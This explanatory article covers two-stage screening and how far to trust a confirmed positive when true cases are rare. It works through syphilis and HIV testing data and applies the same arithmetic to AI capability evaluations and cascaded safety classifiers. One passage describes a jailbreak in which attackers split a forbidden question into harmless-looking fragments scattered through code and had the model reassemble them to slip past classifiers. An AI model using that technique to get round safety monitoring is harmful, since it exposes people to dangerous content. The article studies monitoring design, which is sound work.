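# Two-stage screening for dangerous AI capabilities and outputs: how far to trust a confirmed positive when true cases are rare

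## Why a positive result for something rare is often wrong

Two-stage screening searches a large population for something rare. Every member gets a cheap first test, and only those it flags get a second, more exacting one. Doctors have tested for syphilis this way for decades. AI companies now use similar methods to find out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, and to catch dangerous exchanges among the enormous number of conversations people have with their products. The reason for a second test is that when a condition is rare enough, even a very accurate first test will be wrong about most of what it flags.

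Suppose a health service tests 100,000 people for a condition that 1 in every 1,000 of them has. The test gives the right result for 99% of people with the condition and 99% of people without it. It flags 99 of the 100 people who have the condition, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 who don't, which is 999 people.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test positive | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
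| Test negative | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 people in the top row, who all have a positive result, only 99 have the condition, so the chance that a positive result is right is about 9%. A negative result is much more reliable, because only one of the 98,902 people who test negative has the condition.

The table supplies the four basic terms of the subject:

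- Base rate, or prevalence: the share of everything tested that truly has the condition. Here it is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- Sensitivity: the share of true cases that the test flags, here 99 out of 100.
- Specificity: the share of non-cases that the test leaves unflagged, here 98,901 out of 99,900, or 99%. The remaining 1% is the false positive rate.
- Positive predictive value: the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 99 out of 1,098.

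Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table. *Is “no test is better than a bad test”?*, a paper on mass testing for COVID-19, points out that this makes them properties of the test and not of the population. The positive predictive value comes from a row, which mixes the two columns, so it depends on how many people are in each column.

To fill in such a table, researchers need to know who truly has the condition. They get this from a reference standard, the best available judgment of true status, and compare the test's results with it. An older name is "gold standard", but according to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, researchers have been moving away from it because it suggests an authority that these standards do not always have.

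The same calculation works as a formula, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives in this form (with "prevalence" for base rate):

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

That paper applies it to breast cancer screening, assuming a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%. The chance that a positive result is correct is again about 9%. The condition is ten times as common as in the first example, but the false positive rate is nine times as high, so the two differences nearly cancel.

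Experts get this wrong too. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians, including heads of department, how likely colon cancer was after a positive test for hidden blood in the stool. All 24 were given a base rate of 0.3%, a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 3%. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, but the right answer is about 5%. Another 24 physicians received the same information as counts of people, and 16 of them gave the right answer. Counts make the calculation easier. Of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer and 15 of those test positive, along with roughly 300 people who do not have it.

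### The same test in a different population

Nothing about the test has to change for that 9% to change. Here is the 99% sensitive, 99% specific test again, used on a million people at a time in four populations:

| Base rate | True cases | True cases flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
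| 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the second row and the last, because nearly everyone in those populations is a non-case, but the number of true cases shrinks. As a rule of thumb for a sensitive test, about half the positives are true when the base rate equals the false positive rate, and most are false when the base rate is far lower.

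*The sensitivity and specificity of tests* gives a real example, the exercise electrocardiogram, which records the heart during exertion and has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% for coronary artery disease. In a group of 100 patients, half of whom had the disease, 30 of the 35 positives (86%) were right. If only 5% of people had the disease, the same test would flag 30 people with it and 95 without it in every 1,000 tested, so only 24% of its positives would be right. A doctor who had learned to trust the test in a heart clinic would trust it far too much in a general check-up.

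Some of what AI companies look for is rarer still. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The last row of the table shows a case with about a hundred false alarms for every true one. Rarity also makes the estimates less reliable, because a slight change in the measuring system's false alarm rate could be larger than the true rate it is meant to measure. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can shift the reported numbers significantly.

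*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but adds that they can vary with features of a study or its population. For example, a test may do worse on mild cases than on severe ones, and a new population may have more mild cases. The rates within the table's columns are steadier than those within its rows, but they can still change.

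### What a second test is for

A positive result for a rare condition is more believable when the test has higher specificity. If the test in the first example caught all 100 cases instead of 99, the positive predictive value would stay at about 9%. But if its specificity rose from 99% to 99.9%, the false alarms would fall from 999 to about 100, and about half the positives would be true. Unfortunately, a very specific test is often slow or expensive, and when 100,000 people are tested to find 100 cases, nearly all the effort goes to testing people who don't have the condition.

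Two-stage screening avoids the expense of giving everyone the more specific test. Everyone takes a cheap first test, and only those it flags take the more specific confirmatory test. In the example, that means 1,098 people instead of 100,000. Of those 1,098, 9% have the condition, compared with 0.1% of everyone screened, so the confirmatory test starts from a base rate ninety times as high. This higher base rate does as much as the test's own accuracy to make its positives more reliable.

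When a confirmatory test follows, designers set the first-pass test to flag generously, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to one more test, but a missed case is never checked again. Suppose they loosened the first-pass test in the example until it caught all 100 cases, and its specificity fell to 95% as a result. It would now raise 4,995 false alarms, and only 2% of its positives would be true. That would make it useless as a diagnosis but quite good as a first pass, since it misses no cases and still spares about 95,000 people further testing.

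Engineers found that the same approach saves computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about monitoring Google's Gemini models, traces it to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on detecting objects in images. Their method used a quick, simple step to reject the great majority of negatives, then ran heavier computation only on the uncertain cases that remained.

The second test may not help much. If it gives false positives for the same reasons as the first, the 999 people with false alarms will all test positive again, and their doctors will become more confident in a wrong result.

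### The three uses

Syphilis is a bacterial infection that can eventually damage the brain, eyes and heart. Screening traditionally starts with a nontreponemal test, which looks in the blood for antibodies to fats found in both the bacterium and the human body. Laboratories then confirm a positive with a treponemal test, which detects antibodies to the bacterium itself. The US public health agency's guidance, *CDC Laboratory Recommendations for Syphilis Testing, United States, 2024* (Papp, Park and colleagues, 2024), attributes this order largely to the lower cost of the nontreponemal test. Other infections, recent vaccinations and autoimmune disorders can all cause false positives on the first test, and the guidance cites estimates that these occur in 0.2% to 0.8% of the population. Where one person in 1,000 had syphilis, that would mean between two and eight false positives for every case.

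In the second use, developers test an AI model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This lets it answer questions and write software, and with the right tools it can also carry out long tasks on its own. Developers test new models for abilities that could do great damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems without human direction. They compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a written definition of a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives people who have only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack is to find and exploit previously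 unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, with no human intervention. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

OpenAI's procedure loosely resembles a two-stage screen. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests with preset warning scores, and deeper studies, which may involve outside experts or laboratory work, can follow. But OpenAI's internal safety group can declare a threshold crossed without requesting the deeper studies. One recent case did have two steps. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early results for a model named Astra meant it could not rule out the Critical level. On September 1, after further benchmarks and expert-directed attacks on hardened software, OpenAI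 confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

The base rate is harder to estimate for AI models than for people, because a developer tests a few models rather than thousands of people, and dangerous models may not stay rare. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks. By July 2026, it was treating all three models in a new family as High in both areas (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). By the arithmetic above, a flag from an unchanged test was more likely to be correct in 2026 than a year earlier.

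The third use begins once a model is open to the public. Some users try to get dangerous instructions out of it with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model's safeguards fail. Developers watch for this with classifiers, which assign each item to one of a set of classes, here "harmful" or "harmless". In this setting, a classifier is usually a small AI model itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a lightweight classifier on all traffic and a stronger one on whatever the first flags. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the second step to passing a request up to a manager. The first classifier can be set to flag more requests because a user whose innocent question is flagged still gets an answer if the second classifier clears it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one version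 in which the first classifier sent about 10% of all traffic to the second.

Conversations also differ from blood samples because some users are trying to beat the test. Cunningham and colleagues found attackers who split a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments, scattered them through computer code, and had the model reassemble them. The sensitivity a developer measured last month may not hold against a trick someone invents today.

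In all three settings, someone eventually has to act on a case that has tested positive twice, whether by treating a patient, holding back a model or blocking an answer. When does the second test make a positive result trustworthy, and do the AI screens meet those conditions?

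## How syphilis is screened in two stages and how often its positives hold up

Syphilis offers unusually good evidence on what a second test adds, because laboratories have run the same two kinds of test for decades and counted how often the results disagree. Both tests detect antibodies because most clinics cannot routinely detect the bacterium itself (Tuddenham, Katz and Ghanem, *Syphilis Laboratory Guidelines*, 2020).

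Antibody levels change as syphilis progresses, so its stages matter for screening. Primary syphilis usually appears about three weeks after exposure as a sore, often painless and easy to miss. Secondary syphilis follows some weeks later, commonly with a rash. Without treatment, the infection then becomes latent, causing no symptoms, and can stay that way for years or for life. A few people eventually reach the last stage, tertiary syphilis.

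### The traditional sequence

The first step is a nontreponemal test. A technician mixes the patient's serum (the liquid left after blood clots) with a preparation of fats. If the serum contains antibodies to those fats, the antibodies and fats link together into clumps. The two main versions are the rapid plasma reagin test (RPR) and the Venereal Disease Research Laboratory test (VDRL). In the RPR, the clumps trap charcoal particles, which make them visible to the naked eye. In the VDRL, the technician needs a microscope to see the clumps.

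If the serum reacts, the technician repeatedly dilutes it by half to find the titre, the highest dilution that still reacts. Serum that reacts at 1:16 but not at 1:32 has a titre of 1:16, and a higher titre means more antibody. CDC's *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* count a fourfold change, such as a rise from 1:8 to 1:32, as the smallest meaningful difference between two results. Both results must come from the same kind of test, because RPR titres are often slightly higher than VDRL titres.

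The last step is a treponemal test on every reactive sample. Among the manual tests, Papp and colleagues prefer TPPA, in which gelatin particles coated with material from the bacterium clump together if the serum contains antibodies to it. In a 2015 survey of 1,911 laboratories, about 9% said they did not do this step automatically.

The two results can combine in four ways:

| Nontreponemal test | Treponemal test | Usual meaning |
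| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive | Reactive | Syphilis, either current or treated in the past |
| Reactive | Nonreactive | Biological false positive: something other than syphilis caused the first reaction |
| Nonreactive | Reactive | Treated syphilis, a very early or very old infection, or a false positive treponemal test |
| Nonreactive | Nonreactive | No sign of syphilis, although a very recent infection can look like this |

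A laboratory using the traditional sequence never sees the difference between the last two rows, because it stops after a nonreactive first test.

The second test is useful because it detects different antibodies, so the two tests mostly go wrong for different reasons. A condition that makes someone produce antibodies to the body's own fats will not usually make them produce antibodies to the syphilis bacterium. Treponemal tests can also give false positives. *False-positive treponemal syphilis serology linked to EBV-related heterophile antibodies* describes a young woman whose conflicting results came from a cross-reaction linked to Epstein-Barr virus, a common infection.

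### The reverse sequence

Many laboratories now start with the treponemal test, which a machine runs on every sample. Any reactive sample then gets a nontreponemal test with a titre. If both tests are reactive, the patient has or has had syphilis. If they disagree (a discordant result), the laboratory runs a second treponemal test that uses a different method and different antigens (the substances that antibodies bind to). A reactive result on this third test suggests a real infection, past or present, while a nonreactive one suggests that the first result was false.

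The choice between the sequences depends more on labour and cost than on accuracy. The traditional order saved money when treponemal tests were slow and manual. Automation changed that for laboratories that test many samples, because a machine can process treponemal tests quickly, while most nontreponemal tests still need a person to read them. Small laboratories gain less from automation. In the 2015 survey, 63% of laboratories used the traditional sequence and 16% used the reverse.

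Cost studies disagree about which sequence is better. One analysis that Papp and colleagues cite favoured the traditional sequence where about 0.5% of people had syphilis, but another found the reverse sequence cost-effective in a group where only 0.076% did. Local prices explain some of the disagreement. At 2015 US government rates, a treponemal test cost three times as much as a nontreponemal one, and each extra case found by the reverse sequence cost about $1,242.

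Papp and colleagues accept either sequence and put the agreement between them at about 99%. Nearly everyone tests negative on both, so agreement can be high even when the sequences differ widely in how many people they flag. When researchers ran 1,000 samples from a low-prevalence population through each sequence, the traditional one flagged four people and the reverse one flagged 15. If the four were among the 15, the sequences agreed on 989 of the 1,000 samples, or about 99%, even though the reverse sequence flagged nearly four times as many people.

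### How many cases the first test misses

An ideal first-pass test misses almost nobody. The nontreponemal test comes close to that only in secondary syphilis. These are the ranges that Papp and colleagues and Tuddenham and colleagues give for sensitivity at each stage:

| Stage | Nontreponemal tests | Treponemal tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary | RPR 48.7% to 76.1% in most darkfield studies; 80% to 95% against molecular tests | TPPA 86.2% to 100% |
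| Secondary | Close to 100% | TPPA 100% |
| Early latent | VDRL 82.1% to 100% | 94.4% to 100% for manual tests |
| Late latent | RPR 61%; VDRL 63% to 66% in most studies | 84.5% to 100% for manual tests |
| Tertiary | VDRL 47% to 64% | Usually reactive, but few data |

The two ranges for primary syphilis come from different reference standards. Darkfield microscopy shows live bacteria in fluid from a sore and works best on fresh sores. People with fresh sores may not have developed antibodies yet, so darkfield studies tend to select the patients whom a blood test is most likely to miss. Molecular tests detect the bacterium's genetic material and can do so in older sores too. The choice of patients still leaves a lot of variation unexplained, since one darkfield study of 109 people found an RPR sensitivity of 92.7%. In practice, the RPR's sensitivity in primary syphilis depends on how soon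 people come in for testing.

The low figures for late latent syphilis matter more for screening. People with a sore or a rash have a reason to see a doctor, but people with latent syphilis have no symptoms, and only a routine blood test may find them. Antibodies to the fats fade over time even without treatment. In the largest study that Tuddenham and colleagues reviewed, the RPR reacted in 791 of 1,303 people with late latent syphilis. Under the traditional sequence, the other 512 would not have received the treponemal test.

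In *Biological false-positive tests comprise a high proportion of Venereal Disease Research Laboratory reactions*, Geusau, Kittler and colleagues (2005) examined results from a Vienna hospital that ran both a treponemal test and the VDRL on everyone. Of 5,320 patients with a reactive treponemal test, 3,257 (61%) had a negative VDRL. They concluded that a treponemal test should come first. However, the 61% is not the VDRL's miss rate, because it includes people whose syphilis had already been treated, leaving no infection to detect.

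A nontreponemal test can also miss an infection because the person has too much antibody. To build a lattice, each antibody has to bind more than one fat particle. When antibodies greatly outnumber the particles, each may bind only one, so no clumps form and the sample looks negative. Laboratories call this the prozone effect. Diluting the serum restores the balance and lets clumps form.

The prozone effect is rare. In a study of 46,856 samples, 1,573 were negative on the RPR but positive on the TPPA, and diluting these revealed 36 prozones, fewer than one in every 1,000 samples tested. But the rate was higher in primary syphilis (4.7%) and secondary syphilis (1.8%), when many patients are infectious. Most of the 36 needed a dilution of at least 1:32 to react properly.

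Papp and colleagues advise against diluting every negative sample because the yield would be so low. They ask doctors to request dilution when a patient has symptoms of syphilis but tests negative. The laboratory usually doesn't know about the symptoms, so it relies on the doctor to notice that the result doesn't fit them.

### How often a first positive fails confirmation

Three sets of results differ widely in how often the treponemal test contradicts a reactive nontreponemal one. *Frequency and Characteristics of Biological False-Positive Test Results for Syphilis* (Matthias, Klingler and colleagues, 2019) has the largest set, drawn from reports to health departments in Florida and New York City. The second is the Vienna hospital series, and the third is a group of pregnant women whose results appear in a review, *False-Positive Serologic Reactions for Syphilis* (Potekaev, Zhukova and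 Khamaganova, 2022).

| Population | Reactive nontreponemal results | Not confirmed | Share not confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida and New York City, 2013–2017 | 526,540 tests | 57,580 | 11% |
| Vienna General Hospital, 1988–1999 | 2,799 patients | 736 | 26% |
| Pregnant women | 15 women | 11 | 73% |

The base rate explains much of the gap between the hospital and the pregnant women in how many first positives failed confirmation. In Vienna, about 0.69% of the 300,000 patients were positive on both tests and 0.25% had a biological false positive. Among the 2,156 pregnant women, only 0.19% were positive on both and 0.51% had a false positive. If the women had had the same false positive rate as the Vienna patients, 57% of their first positives would still have failed confirmation, compared with 26% in Vienna, because true cases were rarer among them. The rest of the gap comes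 from the women's higher false positive rate, which is uncertain because only 11 women had false positives.

The 11% from Florida and New York City is harder to compare because it counts tests, not people. Doctors keep measuring the titre of patients they have treated for syphilis, and many of these repeat tests are reactive, which adds to the 526,540 without adding false positives. Matthias and colleagues also counted a result as false only if the person had at least one nonreactive treponemal test and no reactive one, so a reactive result that nobody followed up stayed in the total but could not count as false. The chance that a first positive is false is therefore probably higher than 11% for someone with no history of syphilis.

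Florida's health department has had to deal with these repeats in its daily work. In *Going Off Grid*, Matthias, Keller and colleagues proposed an automated search that first compares each new reactive result with the same person's earlier tests.

A high titre makes a false positive less likely but does not rule it out. More than 90% of the unconfirmed results in Florida and New York City had titres of 1:4 or lower, yet 654 had titres of at least 1:32. Among people with more than one unconfirmed result, 14% showed a fourfold rise between tests, which could look like a new infection in a patient with syphilis. A laboratory that skipped confirmation for high titres would save some work but misdiagnose some of these people.

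*Evaluation of Rapid Syphilis Testing Using the Syphilis Health Check in Florida* (Richards, Matthias and colleagues, 2019) covers a finger-prick treponemal test that health departments in 35 counties used as a first test. Across counties, the share of people with newly found syphilis ranged from 0.4% to 28.2%, and the positive predictive value ranged from 8% to 100%. Specificity varied much less, from 90.1% to 100% in the 11 counties that used the test most. Statewide it was about 95%, below the more than 98% reported for the product. An RPR had contradicted most of the results counted as false positives, so a few may have been old infections that the RPR no longer detected.

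This variation makes it hard to correct unconfirmed results with a single number. *Syphilis screening and treatment in pregnant women*, a study in Kinshasa and Lusaka, describes a recommendation to multiply rates based on nontreponemal tests alone by 0.522, and rates based on treponemal tests alone by 0.536. The adjustment cut the estimated infection rate in Kinshasa from 0.4% to 0.2%. It assumes that about half of first positives are right. In the Vienna series 74% were confirmed, but among the 2,156 pregnant women only 27% were, so the same factor would have been too low for the first group and too high for the second.

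### False alarms in the reverse sequence

Starting with a treponemal test finds more old infections, but in a low-prevalence population it also produces a steady number of false alarms. In the comparison of 1,000 samples, the reverse sequence flagged 15 people. Six of them counted as false alarms because both their RPR and a second treponemal test were nonreactive. Another five had a nonreactive RPR but a reactive second treponemal test, which would fit old infections, treated or untreated. The traditional sequence produced no confirmed false positives.

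CDC found almost the same rate in a much larger sample. Between 2006 and 2010, 866 of 140,176 samples (0.6%) were reactive on the first treponemal test and nonreactive on both follow-up tests. The third test is meant to catch these results before they lead to a diagnosis.

Retesting people later can also help show whether a positive was false. In a study of roughly 100,000 pregnant women, 156 had a reactive automated test but a nonreactive RPR and a nonreactive TPPA. Their doctors retested 77 of them, and within 12 months the reactive result had disappeared in 41 (53%). Treponemal antibodies from a real infection generally last, so those 41 results were probably false positives. The other 36 are harder to interpret, because whatever causes a false positive can also persist. The remaining 79 women had no retest, so the 53% may not hold for the whole group.

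Some clinics have only the first test. *Single-test syphilis serology* reports on an antenatal clinic in Lusaka, Zambia, where 127 of 1,421 pregnant women were positive on a rapid treponemal test. When researchers ran an RPR on 114 of the positive samples, only 31 reacted. A clinic that treated every woman with a positive rapid test would therefore treat more than three times as many as one that required both tests to be positive. Some of the other 83 women may have needed treatment for late latent syphilis that the RPR missed, but the rapid test alone cannot show which women need treatment.

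### What two positive tests do not show

A treponemal test cannot distinguish a current infection from one cured years ago, because the antibodies it detects usually last for life. In two studies that Papp and colleagues cite, about 15% to 25% of people treated for primary syphilis stopped testing positive within two to three years, but nobody treated at a later stage did. Adding more treponemal tests does not help, because they all detect the same lasting antibodies.

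The titre from the nontreponemal test is a better guide because it usually falls at least fourfold in the year after treatment, though in a trial with 541 participants, 14% had a smaller fall after 12 months. Other people stay reactive indefinitely, usually at titres of 1:8 or lower. They can test positive on both tests at every check-up while having no infection that needs treatment.

Doctors therefore need to know the patient's history as well as the results. In the Florida study, 92 of the 442 people with a positive rapid test had already been diagnosed with syphilis, even though staff had used a questionnaire to avoid testing such people. According to *Evaluating progress towards triple elimination of mother-to-child transmission*, a Dutch national register listed between 97 and 135 pregnant women a year as positive for syphilis from 2012 to 2015. In 2016, officials evaluated the laboratory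 results more strictly and reported only 36. The earlier totals had included old infections that needed no treatment.

Even a patient's history sometimes can't explain why she is positive on both tests. *Audit of antenatal screening for syphilis and HIV* covers clinics on the border between Thailand and Myanmar, where 14 of 3,592 pregnant women were positive on both. Three had titres of 1:32, which the clinics readily treated as active infections. Most of the others had low titres. When such a woman had no symptoms, and neither she nor her husband had ever had another partner, counsellors could not work out why she was positive or what to tell the couple. One possible cause is a related disease such as yaws, which spreads by skin contact. Neither type of test can tell these diseases from syphilis.

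Two positive results are good evidence that someone has had syphilis or a closely related infection at some point, but they don't establish that the person needs treatment now. The number of people who do can be much smaller.

### Measuring how often a whole sequence is wrong

The figures so far measure how often the second test fails to confirm a positive from the first, but not how often both tests are wrong about the same person. Such shared errors are hard to measure in syphilis studies because many of them evaluate one antibody test by comparing it with another. HIV testing in the 1980s produced a more direct measurement.

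The HIV sequence also had a cheap first test, an automated immunoassay that the laboratory repeated if it was reactive. The confirmatory test was the Western blot, which separates the virus's proteins into bands and shows which ones a person's antibodies bind. CDC's *Serologic Testing for Antibody to Human Immunodeficiency Virus* (1988) put the specificity of the repeated immunoassay at about 99.8% among Red Cross blood donors and warned that this was not enough on its own in a low-prevalence population.

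Meyer and Pauker (1987), in *Screening for HIV*, estimated the error rate of the whole sequence before anyone had measured it. Plans for much wider testing worried them, including President Reagan's suggestion to screen people applying for marriage licences. They used a false positive rate of 0.4% for the immunoassay. An Army study had found that the first Western blot was falsely positive for 1.17% of the samples that reached it. The product of the two rates is about 0.005%, or one false positive in 20,000 people. If 10 people in 100,000 were infected, the sequence would find those 10 and wrongly flag five others, so a confirmed positive would be right 67% of the time.

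*Measurement of the false positive rate in a screening program* (Burke and colleagues, 1988) checked positive results from the Army's HIV screening of people applying to join the military. It focused on applicants who were very unlikely to be infected: 17- and 18-year-olds from rural counties in states with few AIDS cases. The programme had tested 135,187 of them and found 15 positive. Burke and colleagues ran four more tests on stored serum from all 15, including one that used a genetically engineered viral protein. Fourteen samples were clearly positive on every test, and one was negative.

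That is one false positive in 135,187 people. At a specificity of 99.8%, the immunoassay alone would have produced about 270. Infection was about as common as in Meyer and Pauker's example, at roughly one in 10,000, but at their error rate there would have been about seven false positives. Of the 15 confirmed positives, 14 (93%) were correct.

This rate is based on a single error, and by the usual statistical margin the true error rate could have been as high as about one in 24,000. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) made the result easy to misread by reporting that "the test was 99.9993% accurate" and crediting the screening test. That number is the specificity of the whole sequence, and an applicant with a positive result still had about a 7% chance of being uninfected.

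Other laboratories using the same kinds of test did not always do so well. CDC reported that 10 of 19 laboratories bidding for military contracts failed a required test of their Western blot work at least once. In a separate survey, laboratories tested samples of known status and reported 30 blots with only one band from the virus. They called 18 of these positive and the rest indeterminate or negative. Ten years after the Army study, *False-Positive HIV-1 Test Results in a Low-Risk Screening Setting* (Kleinman, Busch and colleagues, 1998) still described the frequency of false positive Western blots as unknown.

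Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert (1998), in *AIDS counselling for low-risk clients*, reviewed estimates for the full sequence and settled on a false positive rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, only about half of confirmed positives among low-risk German men would be right. They also cite a 1990 trial in which 103 laboratories tested samples without being told which contained HIV antibodies, and wrongly called 1.3% of the negative samples positive. That is probably worse than everyday performance, since such trials often include difficult samples. Even so, the range from 1.3% to less than 0.001% shows that the error rate depends heavily on who runs the tests and how strictly they read them.

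Gigerenzer and colleagues also warn against multiplying the error rates of the two tests, because the errors are not independent. One possible shared source of error is the material used to make the tests. According to CDC, all the licensed tests used virus grown in human-derived cells, and Meyer and Pauker describe two unexpected positive Western blots that turned out to be reactions to the cells, not the virus. Someone with antibodies to those cells might therefore test positive on both tests without having HIV.

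Burke and colleagues credited the low error rate to repeated tests in sequence, strict rules for reading the Western blot, close quality control, and a second blood sample from anyone who tested positive. The second sample guards against mix-ups. If a laboratory puts the wrong name on a tube, every test on that tube, however accurate, will give the wrong person's result, and the only way to find out is to draw blood again. Patient Care's *Routine HIV Screening, Part 2* describes a patient called Jake who learned that his laboratory results belonged to someone else and that he was HIV-negative after all.

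## Calculating how far to trust a positive after two tests

Meyer and Pauker multiplied the error rates of two HIV tests to estimate how often both would be wrong, but Gigerenzer and colleagues warned against doing so. They disagree about what share of the first test's false alarms the second test repeats.

In an example set of one million items, 100 are true cases, so the base rate is 0.01%. The first-pass test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 95 of the true cases, but also 5% of the 999,900 non-cases, which makes 49,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged items are true cases, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.19%. The escalation rate, the share of all items that go on to the confirmatory test, is about 5%.

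### The formula for two tests

An item ends up positive only if both tests flag it. The calculation needs five numbers:

- p: the base rate.
- s₁: the sensitivity of the first-pass test.
- f₁: the false positive rate of the first-pass test.
- k: the share of the first-pass test's true positives that the confirmatory test also flags.
- r: the share of the first-pass test's false alarms that the confirmatory test also flags.

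True cases that both tests flag make up p × s₁ × k of all items, and non-cases that both tests flag make up (1 − p) × f₁ × r. The PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = (p × s₁ × k) ÷ (p × s₁ × k + (1 − p) × f₁ × r)

If the two tests make their errors independently, k is the confirmatory test's sensitivity and r is its false positive rate. Suppose its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 99%. It flags 90 of the 95 true cases and 500 of the 49,995 false alarms, so about 15% of the final positives are true. With a specificity of 99.9%, only 50 false alarms remain and the PPV rises to 64%.

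Odds make the arithmetic easier. The prior odds are the number of true cases divided by the number of non-cases, here 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. A positive result multiplies the odds by the test's likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate:

odds after two positives = p/(1 − p) × s₁/f₁ × k/r

The first-pass test has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The 99% specific confirmatory test has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. Together they multiply the odds by 1,805, which brings the odds to 0.18. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the PPV of 15%. At this base rate, the two ratios must multiply to about 10,000 for half of positives to be true, and to about 90,000 for 90% to be true.

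The second ratio, k/r, has to be estimated from items that the first-pass test has already flagged. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are not independent, the second test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the first test's result. A specificity from a manufacturer's leaflet or a general benchmark was usually measured on a different population.

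### When both tests make the same mistakes

Two tests are conditionally independent if, among items of the same true status, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. If the tests in the example are not independent and the confirmatory test repeats 10% of the first-pass test's false alarms, its likelihood ratio falls from 95 to 9.5 and the PPV falls to 1.8%.

| Confirmatory test | True cases left | False alarms left | PPV |
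| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 99% specific, independent errors | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 99.9% specific, independent errors | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| 99% specific overall, but repeats 10% of false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The second and fourth rows can describe tests with the same published specificity. Run on every non-case in the population, a 99% specific test would raise 9,999 false alarms. If its errors are independent of the first test's, about 500 of them fall on items the first test also flagged. In the fourth row about 5,000 do, so the test is only 90% specific among flagged non-cases and 99.5% specific among the rest. A trial on ordinary items would measure the average, 99%, and its designers would expect a PPV of 15%.

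The usual way to write this down adds a covariance, a number for how much more often two errors coincide than they would by chance. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, take the equations from a 1985 paper by Vacek. With s₂ and f₂ for the confirmatory test's sensitivity and false positive rate in the whole population, they are:

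share of true cases that both tests flag = s₁ × s₂ + c₁

share of non-cases that both tests flag = f₁ × f₂ + c₀

Here c₁ is the covariance among true cases and c₀ is the covariance among non-cases. Both are zero when the tests are conditionally independent. Dividing the second equation by f₁ gives the repeat rate, r = f₂ + c₀/f₁. In the example, c₀ is 0.0045 and f₁ is 0.05, so c₀/f₁ adds nine percentage points to the second test's 1% false positive rate, giving a repeat rate of 10%.

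A covariance of 0.0045 is not extreme. Two tests cannot jointly flag more non-cases than either flags alone, so c₀ can be at most 0.0095 here. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the midpoint of the possible range to represent moderate dependence, and the midpoint here is 0.00475. A covariance of 0.0045 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21.

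The same limit gives designers a reason to prefer a very specific confirmatory test even when they suspect shared errors. A 99.9% specific test raises about 1,000 false alarms in the whole population, so it can repeat at most 2% of the first-pass test's 49,995 false alarms. If all of its false alarms were on items the first-pass test had flagged, the PPV would be 8%, which is far below 64% but more than four times the 1.8% in the last row of the table.

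Dependence among true cases has a small benefit. If both tests tend to catch the same cases, the share that both flag can rise from 90% to at most 95%. That adds at most five true cases, compared with thousands of extra false alarms.

A hidden feature that triggers both tests, as yaws does in syphilis testing, is enough to create a covariance between their errors. About 4,760 harmless items that always trigger both tests, fewer than one in 200 of the population, would produce the 1.8% in the table even if all other errors were independent.

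Dependence between the tests' errors matters more when true cases are rare. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports simulations in which ignoring dependence generally caused small bias, even when a hidden feature had a moderate effect on both tests. But in the example, both tests would flag only 0.05% of non-cases if their errors were independent, so a covariance of 0.45 percentage points would raise that share to 0.5%, multiplying the false alarms by ten. The same covariance might hardly matter in a study of a common disease.

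### Why repeating a test adds little

If independence held, designers would not need a better second test. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis of a rare disease, provided the repeats stay conditionally independent. Four positives in a row from the first-pass test in the example would each multiply the odds by 19, giving a PPV of 93%.

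Real repeats rarely behave like this. A computer program that always gives the same answer to the same input would flag all 49,995 false alarms again, and its second positive would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Repetition removes errors caused by accidents, such as a contaminated sample, but not errors caused by a lasting property of the item that triggers the test when the condition is absent.

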